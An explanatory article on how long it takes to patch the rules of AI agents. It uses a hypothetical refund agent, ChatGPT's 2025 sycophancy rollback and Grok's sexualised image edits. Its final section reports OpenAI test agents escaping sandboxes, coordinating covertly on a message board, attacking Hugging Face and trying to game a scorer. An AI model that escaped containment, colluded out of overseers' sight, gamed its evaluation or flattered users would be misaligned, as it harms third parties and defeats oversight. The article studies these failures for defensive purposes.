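# How long it takes to patch the rules governing an AI agent, and why that delay matters

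## What an agent's rules are and how the delay in changing them is measured

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools or accounts, such as sending an email, changing a customer's record or paying out money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Its rules are everything that determines what it may do, from the permissions on its accounts to the principles its developer trained into the underlying model. People write most of these rules before the agent starts work, and they miss cases. When someone discovers a missed case, the agent usually keeps acting while people confirm the problem, write a correction (a patch), approve it and put it into force. The patch delay is the time from the discovery until an approved patch governs what the agent does.

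Suppose an online retailer lets an agent handle refunds. The agent's instructions include the line "If an item arrives damaged, refund the full price of the order." Whoever wrote it was thinking of orders with a single item. When a customer who bought a $900 laptop and a $6 cable reports that the cable came broken, the agent follows its instructions exactly and refunds $906. The accounts department notices two days later, and three more days pass before every copy of the agent refunds only the damaged item. During those five days, the agent also overpays other customers who report broken cables in mixed orders.

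### What counts as a rule gap

The retailer has a rule gap: a situation in which the rules in force permit or require something their authors would reject, or forbid something they want. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, give the idea an exact form. Treat a policy as a function that takes a situation *s* and an action *a* and returns either "permit" or "deny". The written policy is one such function and the intended policy is another. The gap is the set of pairs on which they disagree:

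gap = {(*s*, *a*) : written(*s*, *a*) ≠ intended(*s*, *a*)}

A single pair is enough to show that the written policy differs from the intended one. At the retailer, *s* is "an order of two items, one of them damaged" and *a* is "refund $906". The written policy permits that action and the intended policy denies it. The written policy can also deny an action that the intended policy permits, as when a 30-day limit makes the agent turn away a customer whose parcel only arrived on day 31.

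An agent that disobeys a sound rule has a different fault from one that follows a bad rule, and rewriting the rule may not fix it. The two faults can look identical from outside, because either can cause the wrong amount of money to leave an account.

Careful drafting makes gaps in the rules rarer but doesn't eliminate them. In *VEPA*, Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) note that safety requirements for agents are rarely complete before deployment, because new uses and new attacks turn up afterwards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly says that some situations appear only once people use the company's models at scale. A gap can also open without any change to the rules. If the retailer connects its agent to a gift-card system, a previously harmless refund rule may let a customer exchange a broken cable for store credit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*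 (2026) uses the term "control lag" for the general problem of consequential changes to a system coming faster than people can assess and respond to them. Such a lag doesn't necessarily cause harm, since the existing restrictions may already cover the new tool, and the retailer can hold the tool back until the rules are ready.

### Where the rules sit

An agent's rules sit in several layers, and people change each layer in a different way. The time a patch takes depends heavily on which layer it changes.

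Access permissions determine which tools and accounts the agent can use. An agent without the refund tool cannot pay a refund, whatever its instructions. Changes to permissions usually take effect within minutes. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, an edited access policy typically takes two minutes to spread through the company's systems, and potentially seven or longer. Removing an agent from a group that holds the permission typically takes several minutes, but can take hours, and removals generally spread more slowly than additions. This is a problem because an operator (the organisation running the agent) in a hurry will nearly always want to take access away, and the agent may still be able to use that access until the change has spread.

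Permissions are also imprecise. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that access control usually ignores what an agent did earlier, so it cannot distinguish a proper use of a permission from an improper one. The retailer could withdraw the refund tool in a few minutes, but that would stop all legitimate refunds as well as the overpayments.

A filter is a separate check that inspects messages or proposed actions and can block them. How quickly engineers can change it depends on how it is built. They usually build one by training a small model, called a classifier, on thousands of labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable content. The classifier never receives the written policy, so engineers have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an alternative: a model that reads the written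 policy each time it judges something, so developers can change its behaviour by editing the text. OpenAI says its internal version lets it update policies in live products faster than retraining would, but doesn't say how much faster. In some launches, however, OpenAI used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power on this kind of safety reasoning, and it found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

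The system prompt, the block of instructions that an operator places ahead of each conversation, is probably the easiest layer to change. *Prompt Versioning and Rollback* (Nowicki, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's hosting service for agents, uses a single command to replace the prompt. But a prompt does not enforce its instructions. Kaptein and colleagues stress that an instruction only makes a forbidden action less likely, because the model can misread it, ignore it or be manipulated into overriding it.

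Many agents also look things up in policy documents, such as a returns manual. Editing a page takes minutes, but the page often belongs to the legal or finance department, and customers may hold a published copy, so a new sentence can change what the company has promised. Choi and colleagues place the bottleneck before the edit, when someone has to find where the text differs from what was intended and work out how to reconcile the two.

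Trained principles are the slowest layer to change. Developers write them down in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, then train models to follow them. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training may lag behind changes to the text. Training can also instil behaviour that contradicts the document, in which case editing the text does not fix the behaviour. Microsoft's timetable is longer. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported in mid-September that the company had released a draft code to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, which leaves at least three and a half months between the draft and the development it is meant to guide.

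*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that operators suspend an agent as soon as the provider releases a new version of the underlying model, rebuild the baseline for monitoring the agent's reasoning, and reinstate the agent only after it passes new tests. The developer would therefore test a correction to the trained layer, and each operator would then test it again.

If a fault lies in a model's training, which is slow to change, an operator can often add a line to the system prompt or remove a tool the same day. This stopgap is only a partial fix, but it limits harm until the full patch is ready.

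### From the first wrong action to the last

The retailer's five days begin with the first overpayment, on a Saturday at 9:00. The accounts department notices on Monday at 9:00.

| Stage | What happens at the imaginary retailer | Hours | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent overpays customers; nobody has noticed | 48 | Detection time |
| Confirmation | Staff read the logs and find that the agent followed its instructions | 4 | Patch delay |
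| Drafting | A manager rewrites the refund line | 2 | Patch delay |
| Testing | Engineers try the new line on past cases | 18 | Patch delay |
| Approval | The draft waits for the head of finance | 30 | Patch delay (approval time) |
| Release | The new version goes to a few conversations, then to all new ones | 14 | Patch delay |
| Uptake | The last conversations under the old version end | 4 | Patch delay |

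Detection time comes before the patch delay and should be measured separately because the two have different remedies. Better monitoring shortens detection time, but it doesn't help when a draft is sitting in someone's inbox. The patch delay should include the time spent confirming the problem. If the clock started only when the company agreed that it had a problem, it could investigate slowly and still appear to patch quickly.

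Drafting took two hours here and testing took eighteen, which is more reasonable than it looks because testing has to check for two kinds of error. Nguyen and colleagues define the first as a conflict, in which two rules apply to the same case and give opposite decisions. Suppose the retailer's patch is "refuse any refund above the price of the damaged item", and an older rule allows a refund of the whole order when a parcel comes more than ten days late. Both rules now apply to a late parcel with a broken cable in it. The second kind is a regression, a wrong decision in a case that the old rules got right. Under the old rules, a customer who bought a camera body and a lens as two items, and whose lens arrived cracked, might properly have been refunded for both. Now the agent refunds only the lens, and the customer is left with a camera body and no working lens.

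In the system that Nguyen and colleagues built, a language model proposes patches and a conventional program rejects any that contain a conflict. The system then searches the remaining candidates, weighing the failures repaired against the regressions caused. It uses a new rule to decide live cases only after enough evidence has accumulated in the rule's favour. This makes bad patches less likely to take effect, but it also delays good ones.

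Nowicki gives a small example of a regression. The agent in the tutorial sorts customer-support tickets among four teams, and with its first prompt it sorts 19 of 20 test tickets correctly. A product manager wants more tickets about the company's programming interface to reach the platform team, so she adds a rule that sends that team any ticket mentioning usage, quotas or rate limits. But the company bills by usage, so customers with billing questions mention it too. The number of billing tickets sorted correctly falls from four out of five to two. The platform team's score stays at five out of five, so the patch broke two cases in this test and fixed none. Twenty tickets is a small sample, but it was enough to catch the mistake, and fixing it only required pointing the software back at version 1.

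Approval can take almost any amount of time. The service in Nowicki's tutorial has no approval step of its own, and anyone with a key to the workspace can change the prompt. Nowicki therefore recommends that live systems always request a numbered version of the prompt, and that a change of number go through the company's normal review. People can then edit drafts without waiting for approval, and only the decision that affects customers needs review. At OpenAI, anyone may propose a change to the Model Spec, but a broad set of people from different parts of the company has to approve the final text.

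Release often takes longer than it technically needs to, for good reason. A staged rollout sends the new version to a small share of systems first, so that a fault shows up before it reaches everyone. For rules that a central program enforces, Kaptein and colleagues similarly advise running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have done, comparing the record with a representative sample of the agents' work, and then switching on enforcement. They add that a live change to such rules reaches all agents immediately, which helps when the patch is good but also means that a faulty one affects every agent at once.

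With system prompts, by contrast, uptake can lag behind release. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, the configured system prompt on the company's service stays the same throughout a session, which is one continuous run of an agent's work. An operator can change a running session's tools and permissions, but only while the agent is idle. If the agent is busy, the operator has to interrupt it and wait. If the session has started a workflow run, a longer automated job, the change fails even after an interruption, and the operator must ask the agent to stop the job or wait for it to end. Some models accept an extra instruction mid-session, which can serve as a stopgap.

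Delegation between agents adds another delay. According to Anthropic's *Define your agent*, an agent that hands work to a second agent keeps using the version of the second agent on its own list until someone updates the list. A retailer whose front-desk agent passes refunds to a specialist agent could patch the specialist and still overpay, because the front-desk agent would keep using the old version. Archiving the old agent would not help immediately, because archiving blocks new sessions but lets existing ones continue.

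### How many actions a gap affects

Three days may be a long patch delay or a short one, depending on how much the agent does in the meantime. Exposure is the number of actions that a rule gap affects before it closes. While conditions stay steady, it is a simple product:

exposure = action rate × share of actions that meet the gap × time

The action rate is the number of actions an agent or group of agents takes per hour. All the numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

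Let the retailer run 1,000 copies of its agent at 60 actions an hour each, and let one action in 10,000 meet the gap. Together the copies take 60,000 actions an hour, and 6 of those are overpayments. Over the three days of the patch delay that comes to 432. Over 43 days, a length of delay that occurs in security patching, it comes to 6,192. The 30 hours of waiting for approval account for 180 of the 432, more than any other stage. Detection time adds another 288, for a total exposure of 720. (The product slightly overstates the last stages, when some conversations already run on the new version.)

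If 100 human clerks replaced the agents, each following the same faulty instruction and taking 10 actions an hour, they would together take 1,000 actions an hour and make one overpayment every ten hours. Even working round the clock, they would make about 7 overpayments in three days and 103 in 43 days. They would need 180 days to make the 432 overpayments that the agents make in three. The comparison is generous to the agents in one respect, because it assumes that a clerk would pay $906 for a broken cable without asking anybody.

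The steady formula also assumes that customers run into the gap by accident. Suppose instead that one of them posts the trick on a forum, and people start adding a cheap cable to large orders on purpose. If the hourly number of affected actions starts at *r* and doubles every *d* hours, the exposure after *T* hours is

exposure = *r* × (*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With 6 overpayments an hour at the start and a doubling every 12 hours, three days contain six doublings. The exposure is then 6 × 17.3 × 63, or about 6,500, some fifteen times the steady figure, and by the end the agents are making 384 overpayments an hour.

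This growth cannot last. At the same pace, all 60,000 hourly actions would be overpayments within a week, and the retailer would run out of willing customers well before that. The formula that assumes growth therefore suits the first days of a gap but would give absurd results over 43 days.

Within those first days, growth in use makes a faster patch more valuable. When use of the gap is steady, finishing the patch 12 hours sooner prevents 72 of 432 overpayments, or a sixth. When use doubles every 12 hours, finishing 12 hours sooner prevents about half of the overpayments, because about half occur in the last 12 hours. Late detection also does more damage when use is growing. If the trick had been spreading since the first overpayment on Saturday, the agents would already have been making 96 overpayments an hour by Monday morning, and the same three-day patch delay would have allowed about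 105,000.

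## ChatGPT in April 2025 and Grok in January 2026: chatbots corrected after release

The retailer example is hypothetical, but two real corrections have documented dates. OpenAI published a chronology of an April 2025 fault that made ChatGPT flatter its users. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a regulator the dates for a fault in its chatbot Grok the following winter. Grok was turning photographs of real people into sexualised images and posting them on the social network X through its own account, which makes it the closer of the two to an agent.

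### Flattery in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It paid compliments, endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour matters more when people ask a chatbot for personal advice, as many ChatGPT users did. Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

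Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly acknowledged the problem on the Sunday. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes him promising fixes "some today and some this week", and the fixes came on that schedule. But he blamed "the last couple of" updates, whereas OpenAI's later account covers only one. If an earlier update had already made the model more flattering, the fault was more than three days old when the company acted.

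OpenAI could change the prompt within hours because it is only text, and editing it doesn't alter the model. But the flattery came from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that OpenAI had released new weights as well as a new prompt. To undo that, engineers had to replace the model while people were using it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair. The company says it spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

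A day is still very fast for a change to a model's trained behaviour, and it was possible only because the earlier version already existed and had served the same users. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, so a newly trained replacement would presumably have taken much longer than a day. The update also contained work on memory and fresher data, and Altman thought parts of it were very good. The rollback removed those parts along with the flattery.

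OpenAI staff first repaired ChatGPT by changing its system prompt, before they had correctly explained the fault. The new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives both wordings. OpenAI had instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe" in the old prompt, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" in the new one. An OpenAI employee had written that the original system message had unintended effects, but OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about vibes was not the cause of the fault.

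A stopgap can work even if the diagnosis is wrong, since an instruction against flattery pushes the model away from flattery whatever caused the habit. The danger is that people treat the stopgap as the full patch. If OpenAI had done this with its new prompt, the flattering model would have stayed in service with one paragraph of text to restrain it. OpenAI says it meant the prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gave no measurement of how well it worked.

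### A written rule without a test

OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery, so it did not need a new one. The 11 April edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) was two weeks old when the update went out, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the spec as telling models "don't be sycophantic". The problem was in the training, where the model had learned something that the written rules discouraged.

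The model learned this through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal could reward agreement. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI concluded in its early assessment that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

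Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety evaluations and a trial on a small number of users, and had experienced staff talk to the model at length. None of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

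The user trial came closest to ordinary use but was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people reward agreeable answers during training, they will probably reward them in a trial too, so the bias that helped cause the problem also made the trial results look good.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable data over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. Sunday 27 April is still the fairer date for the discovery, and so for the start of the patch delay, because an unexplained feeling that a model is off doesn't identify a gap that anyone could patch. But the testers' doubts could have justified a few more days of testing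 before anybody outside the trial received the update.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. This policy will also delay some updates that turn out to be harmless.

### Grok's image edits

The fullest chronology of the Grok case is in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings under Canadian privacy law, which include the companies' own account. X Corp. runs the social network X, and xAI, which has the same owner, develops Grok. From about April 2025, any X user could tag Grok's account under a photograph and ask for an edited version, which the account posted publicly in reply. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X,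 including pictures other people had posted.

Journalists had reported in May 2025, before the button existed, that users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes the requests as escalating throughout December. On 28 December the Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls. X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they learned of the problem that day, started a crisis protocol and began searching for images to remove.

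Requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, counted 311,762 images from the Grok account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. The next day, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the Grok account had posted about "lapses in safeguards" that it was "urgently fixing". The chatbot generates the account's replies, so that post is weak evidence of what xAI's engineers were doing.

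On 8 January X stopped the account from making images for anyone without a paid subscription. (AI Forensics and The Independent date this to 9 January, perhaps because of time zones.) The restriction did not by itself change what subscribers could ask for. AI Forensics found that verified users had accounted for 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users carried on as before, the paywall cut the number of images by about 78 per cent. People without a subscription could still edit images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

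On 14 January X announced a broader block in a statement quoted by DW. One rule prevented the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" and applied to all users, including paying ones. A second rule blocked the generation of such images, but only in countries where they are illegal.

The companies gave the Canadian regulator a somewhat different timeline. They said xAI had already blocked sexualised edits by the Grok account on 8 January, the day of the paywall, and on 14 January had extended the block to the version of Grok inside X and to the separate Grok app and website. xAI also said "adversarial users" had caused the trouble by using innocent-sounding words to get round its safeguards.

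That explanation is hard to accept for most of the images. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked without any tricks. SpaceDaily's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, likewise describes users simply asking for a bikini or the removal of clothes. Some people may well have used coded words to get more explicit material, but X would hardly have needed to announce a ban on bikini edits if its safeguards already refused plain requests for them.

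### Eleven thousand images an hour

The most widely reported count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that the Grok account produced between 29 December and 8 January. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* sets out, the researchers classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised and scaled this up to 3,002,712. Those eleven days contain 264 hours, so the average is

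3,002,712 ÷ 264 ≈ 11,400 sexualised images an hour

or about 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000, or 88 an hour.

Random sampling adds little uncertainty to the larger figure. With a sample of 20,000 images, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 31,000 images on an estimate of three million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 cases, so its margin is proportionally wider, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

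Classification is a bigger source of doubt. The researchers used AI to help sort the images, although South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a Center spokesperson describing the sample as manually reviewed. Their definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, as well as sexual poses. It depended on what an image showed, so it would include a picture someone made of themselves for fun. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number made without consent must be lower by an unknown amount.

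Other counts suggest the order of magnitude is right. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of all the images were sexualised images of women. That is 1.8 million in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. Earlier news reports, which the Canadian regulator cites without endorsing any total, put the rate at more than 6,000 an hour. At the lowest of these rates, one day's delay meant more than 140,000 further images.

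The Center's eleven-day period also happens to match the patch delay almost exactly. It begins the day after the companies say they became aware of the problem and ends the day they introduced their first technical measures. By the companies' own dates, nearly all of the three million images came after they discovered the problem, and faster detection would not have prevented those images unless the companies had also acted faster.

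### Whether the block held

On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that people could still make the images, and TechSpot mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. On the Grok account itself, though, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen. AI Forensics had put it at 53 per cent between 25 December and 1 January, and by 13 and 14 January it was below 10 per cent. A paywall would reduce the number of images but not obviously this share, so the fall gives some support to xAI's claim that it had blocked such edits on the account before the public announcement.

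xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had extended the block to the app and website on 14 January, but later evidence casts doubt on this. AI Forensics reported that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals on 20 January. Two days later, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not cover the app or website at all. Either the extension failed or it was much narrower than xAI described.

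In March, X Corp. told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but gave no baseline figure. The regulator called the response insufficient and untimely, and recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image model until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies replied that a suspension was unwarranted and listed further measures, including better detection of requests to remove clothing and a subscription requirement for parts of the app. The regulator published its findings on 11 June, 165 days after the companies say they learned of the problem. It still considered the complaint unresolved because the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked.

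A day later IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit images still on the Grok platform. A patch to the chatbot's rules does not remove images already on the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had found the same problem in January. According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January, a week after the paywall. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, was still publishing updates in mid-October on the investigation it had opened on 12 January.

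### Going back to an old version or writing a new rule

| | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the faulty release | 24 April 2025 | 23–24 December 2025 (the button; similar edits were possible earlier) |
| Discovery, by the company's account | 27 April | 28 December |
| Detection time | About 3 days | 4 to 5 days |
| First change to what the chatbot did | Same night | 8 January, after 11 days |
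| Fuller patch | About 29 April, after 2 days | 14 January, after 17 days; outside tests dispute that it covered the app and website |

The detection times are similar if one counts from the button's release and accepts the companies' accounts of when they knew. The large difference comes after detection. If the reports of May 2025 count as the discovery, Grok's patch delay was about eight months.

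OpenAI was reversing its own change and had an earlier model it was willing to run, so it could restore that model before deciding how much praise counts as flattery.

xAI had no equivalent version to return to. Removing the new button would have made the edits less convenient, but users could already request them from the Grok account, where most of the trouble occurred. The company's written policy already banned sexualising children and "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner", and for images that broke those rules it needed better enforcement. A picture of a stranger in a bikini is not clearly pornographic, however, and a general ban on sexual content would have conflicted with a product that xAI sold partly on its freedom to make adult images: the previous August it had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for them. Somebody had to decide which clothes counted as revealing, whether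 the rule covered only real people, in which countries it applied, and whether paying customers were exempt. The leotards that Conger and colleagues found a week after the announcement show how quickly users reach the edge of such a definition.

It is unclear how many of the eleven days xAI spent on these decisions and how many on engineering. But the need for a new rule explains the slow patch better than it explains the lack of an early stopgap, because xAI could have switched off image editing for the Grok account on 28 December and worked out the definition afterwards. The two counts of all images are 4.6 million from 29 December and 4.4 million from 31 December, which suggests that about 95 per cent came on or after that second date. The percentage is approximate because the counts come from different data. Even a pause that took two days to arrange would have prevented most of the damage.

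Such a pause would also have stopped legitimate edits, since the Center estimated that about a third of the images were not sexualised. It would have removed a popular feature during a record week for X, whose head of product wrote on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and there is no direct evidence that the high engagement delayed the fix.

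OpenAI's two-day correction is therefore a poor guide to how long most rule gaps will take to fix. A rollback works when a recent change caused the fault and the previous version was acceptable. The retailer's refund line was wrong from the day it was written, so there is no correct version to restore. Like xAI, the retailer would have to write a new rule, and it would have to decide whether to leave the refund tool on until the rule was ready.

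## OpenAI and Anthropic test agents in 2026: warnings, a partial fix and a restart

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI staff had several chances to switch off a group of misbehaving internal test agents while working out what was wrong. OpenAI was using the agents to measure how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Most of the trouble came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The case is valuable because its timing is unusually well documented. OpenAI has published a technical report that gives the times of the main events to the minute. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has published its own timeline because the agents broke into its systems.

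### From the first sighting to containment

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to control its access to the internet. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that agents were getting online when they shouldn't have been able to, and were leaving one another messages on a company service for distributing software packages. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit security flaws, and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

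Late on 4 July (all times are UTC), the agents' heavy use brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline the next day, made repairs on 5 and 6 July, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached the internet by another route. From 11 to 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company contained the agents on 20 July.

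| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: staff see disallowed internet access | 27 June: security alert, and advice that the run can continue | 32 days |
| 27 June: the advice | 5 July: OpenAI takes the service offline | 8 days |
| 5 July: service offline | 7 July: tests resume | 2 days |
| 7 July: tests resume | 8 July: an agent gets online by another route | 1 day at most |
| 8 July: the new route | 11 July: agents first extract data from Hugging Face's systems | 3 days |
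| 11 July: first compromise | 19 July: OpenAI's alert | 8 days |
| 19 July: the alert | 20 July: containment | 1 day |

The whole sequence lasted 55 days. How much of that was patch delay depends on how one defines the gap. If the gap was that test agents could get onto the internet without permission, staff discovered it around 26 May and the patch delay was the full 55 days.

If each route out was instead a separate gap, OpenAI closed the old one in early July and discovered the new one on 19 July, eleven and a half days after an agent first used it. Staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. On this reading, the patch delay was short, and detection accounted for 98 per cent of the time between the agent's first use of the new route and the start of the shutdown.

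The longer figure better reflects what went wrong. The team in May had seen the forbidden behaviour itself, much stronger evidence than some ChatGPT testers had in 2025, when they felt that a model was slightly off. The agents in July did the same thing as the agents in May by different means.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

By early July, about 40 days had passed since the May sighting and eight days since responders identified the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or understand what the messages between agents meant. They were repairing a software break-in without knowing that the intruders were cooperating.

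OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. A plausible explanation is that hacking tests set off security alarms even when nothing is wrong, so the staff on call had grounds to treat this alarm as part of the exercise. Concern about disruption is a less convincing explanation. Unlike pausing Grok's image edits, which would have taken a popular feature away from the public, pausing this run would mainly have delayed some test results.

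When the failed service set off an alert on 5 July, staff took it offline the same day. An outage stops other people's work, and it is hard to dispute that something is wrong. The earlier warnings were about what agents might do next, and someone had to interpret them. OpenAI says this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety incident and security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It has since promised to specify who can decide to pause a test and which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate.

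Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the technical report by the IT services company noze, describes how several layers of security software detected signs of the attack. Nobody connected them in time, partly because the alerts were given too low a priority. Hugging Face still ended the intrusion within about two and a half days of the first compromise, by cutting off network access on 13 July. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

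OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about its agents' part in the breach until a week after it happened. It made the connection indirectly, through the 19 July alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company says did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. If those agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

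Outsiders have checked only part of this story. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models behaved up to 13 July. The account of what staff knew and decided therefore comes only from OpenAI. It is not especially flattering to the company, which concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

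Stopping the run earlier might not have prevented the July attack, though. If OpenAI had stopped it on 27 June, the company would probably have repaired the package service and restarted the run, as it did a week later. The pause would have helped only if staff had used it to find out why the agents kept looking for a way out.

### A patch for the route

The July repair took less than five and a half hours. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had a rebuilt service running at 01:16 the next morning. OpenAI records three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service, all of which failed, as its designers intended. About 47 hours after it came online, an agent reached an outside address by a route that OpenAI didn't know about.

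Responders had changed the agents' permissions, but the habit of looking for unintended routes came at least partly from training, which takes much longer to change. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for completing tasks by tampering with their surroundings, which made them more likely to try it again. This behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype.

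The delay in May and June may have made this worse. OpenAI says it trained the agents responsible for the new message board while the old board and the unapproved internet access were available. If the agents learned from those opportunities, the delay allowed the problem to spread from the permissions to the model, where fixing the permissions could not remove it.

The test itself also gave agents a reason to look for ways round it. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 are 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The evaluation probably still contained them when it resumed on 7 July, in which case the agents had the same incentive as before.

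OpenAI and the outside investigators describe that incentive differently. In OpenAI's account, the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers. Forlini reports their finding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make their answers pass as honest. A patch that hid the solutions more carefully would remove the motive in OpenAI's account, but would do little about agents that were mainly trying to fool the scorer.

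The behaviour could also be reduced without retraining. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the evaluation with the system prompt and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product, and the tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than one per cent of its earlier level. OpenAI removes some safeguards from these tests to measure a model's full ability, but it could tell the model to stay inside the test and still measure how well it attacks its assigned target. Although such an instruction might have been a useful stopgap in July, it would only have made attacks outside the test less likely, so a secure sandbox would still have been necessary.

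### What the agents did in the meantime

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), a replay of the attack built from recovered logs, contains 17,613 actions. The first dates from 02:28 on 9 July and, by noze's account, the last from 14:14 on 13 July, which is just under 108 hours later. The average is

17,613 ÷ 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour

or one every 22 seconds. The pace was uneven. The busiest day, 11 July, had 7,677 actions, about 320 an hour, while the day before had only 1,135.

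According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini reports that the 1,200 agents sent one another about 70,000 messages, roughly four for every action that Hugging Face recovered.

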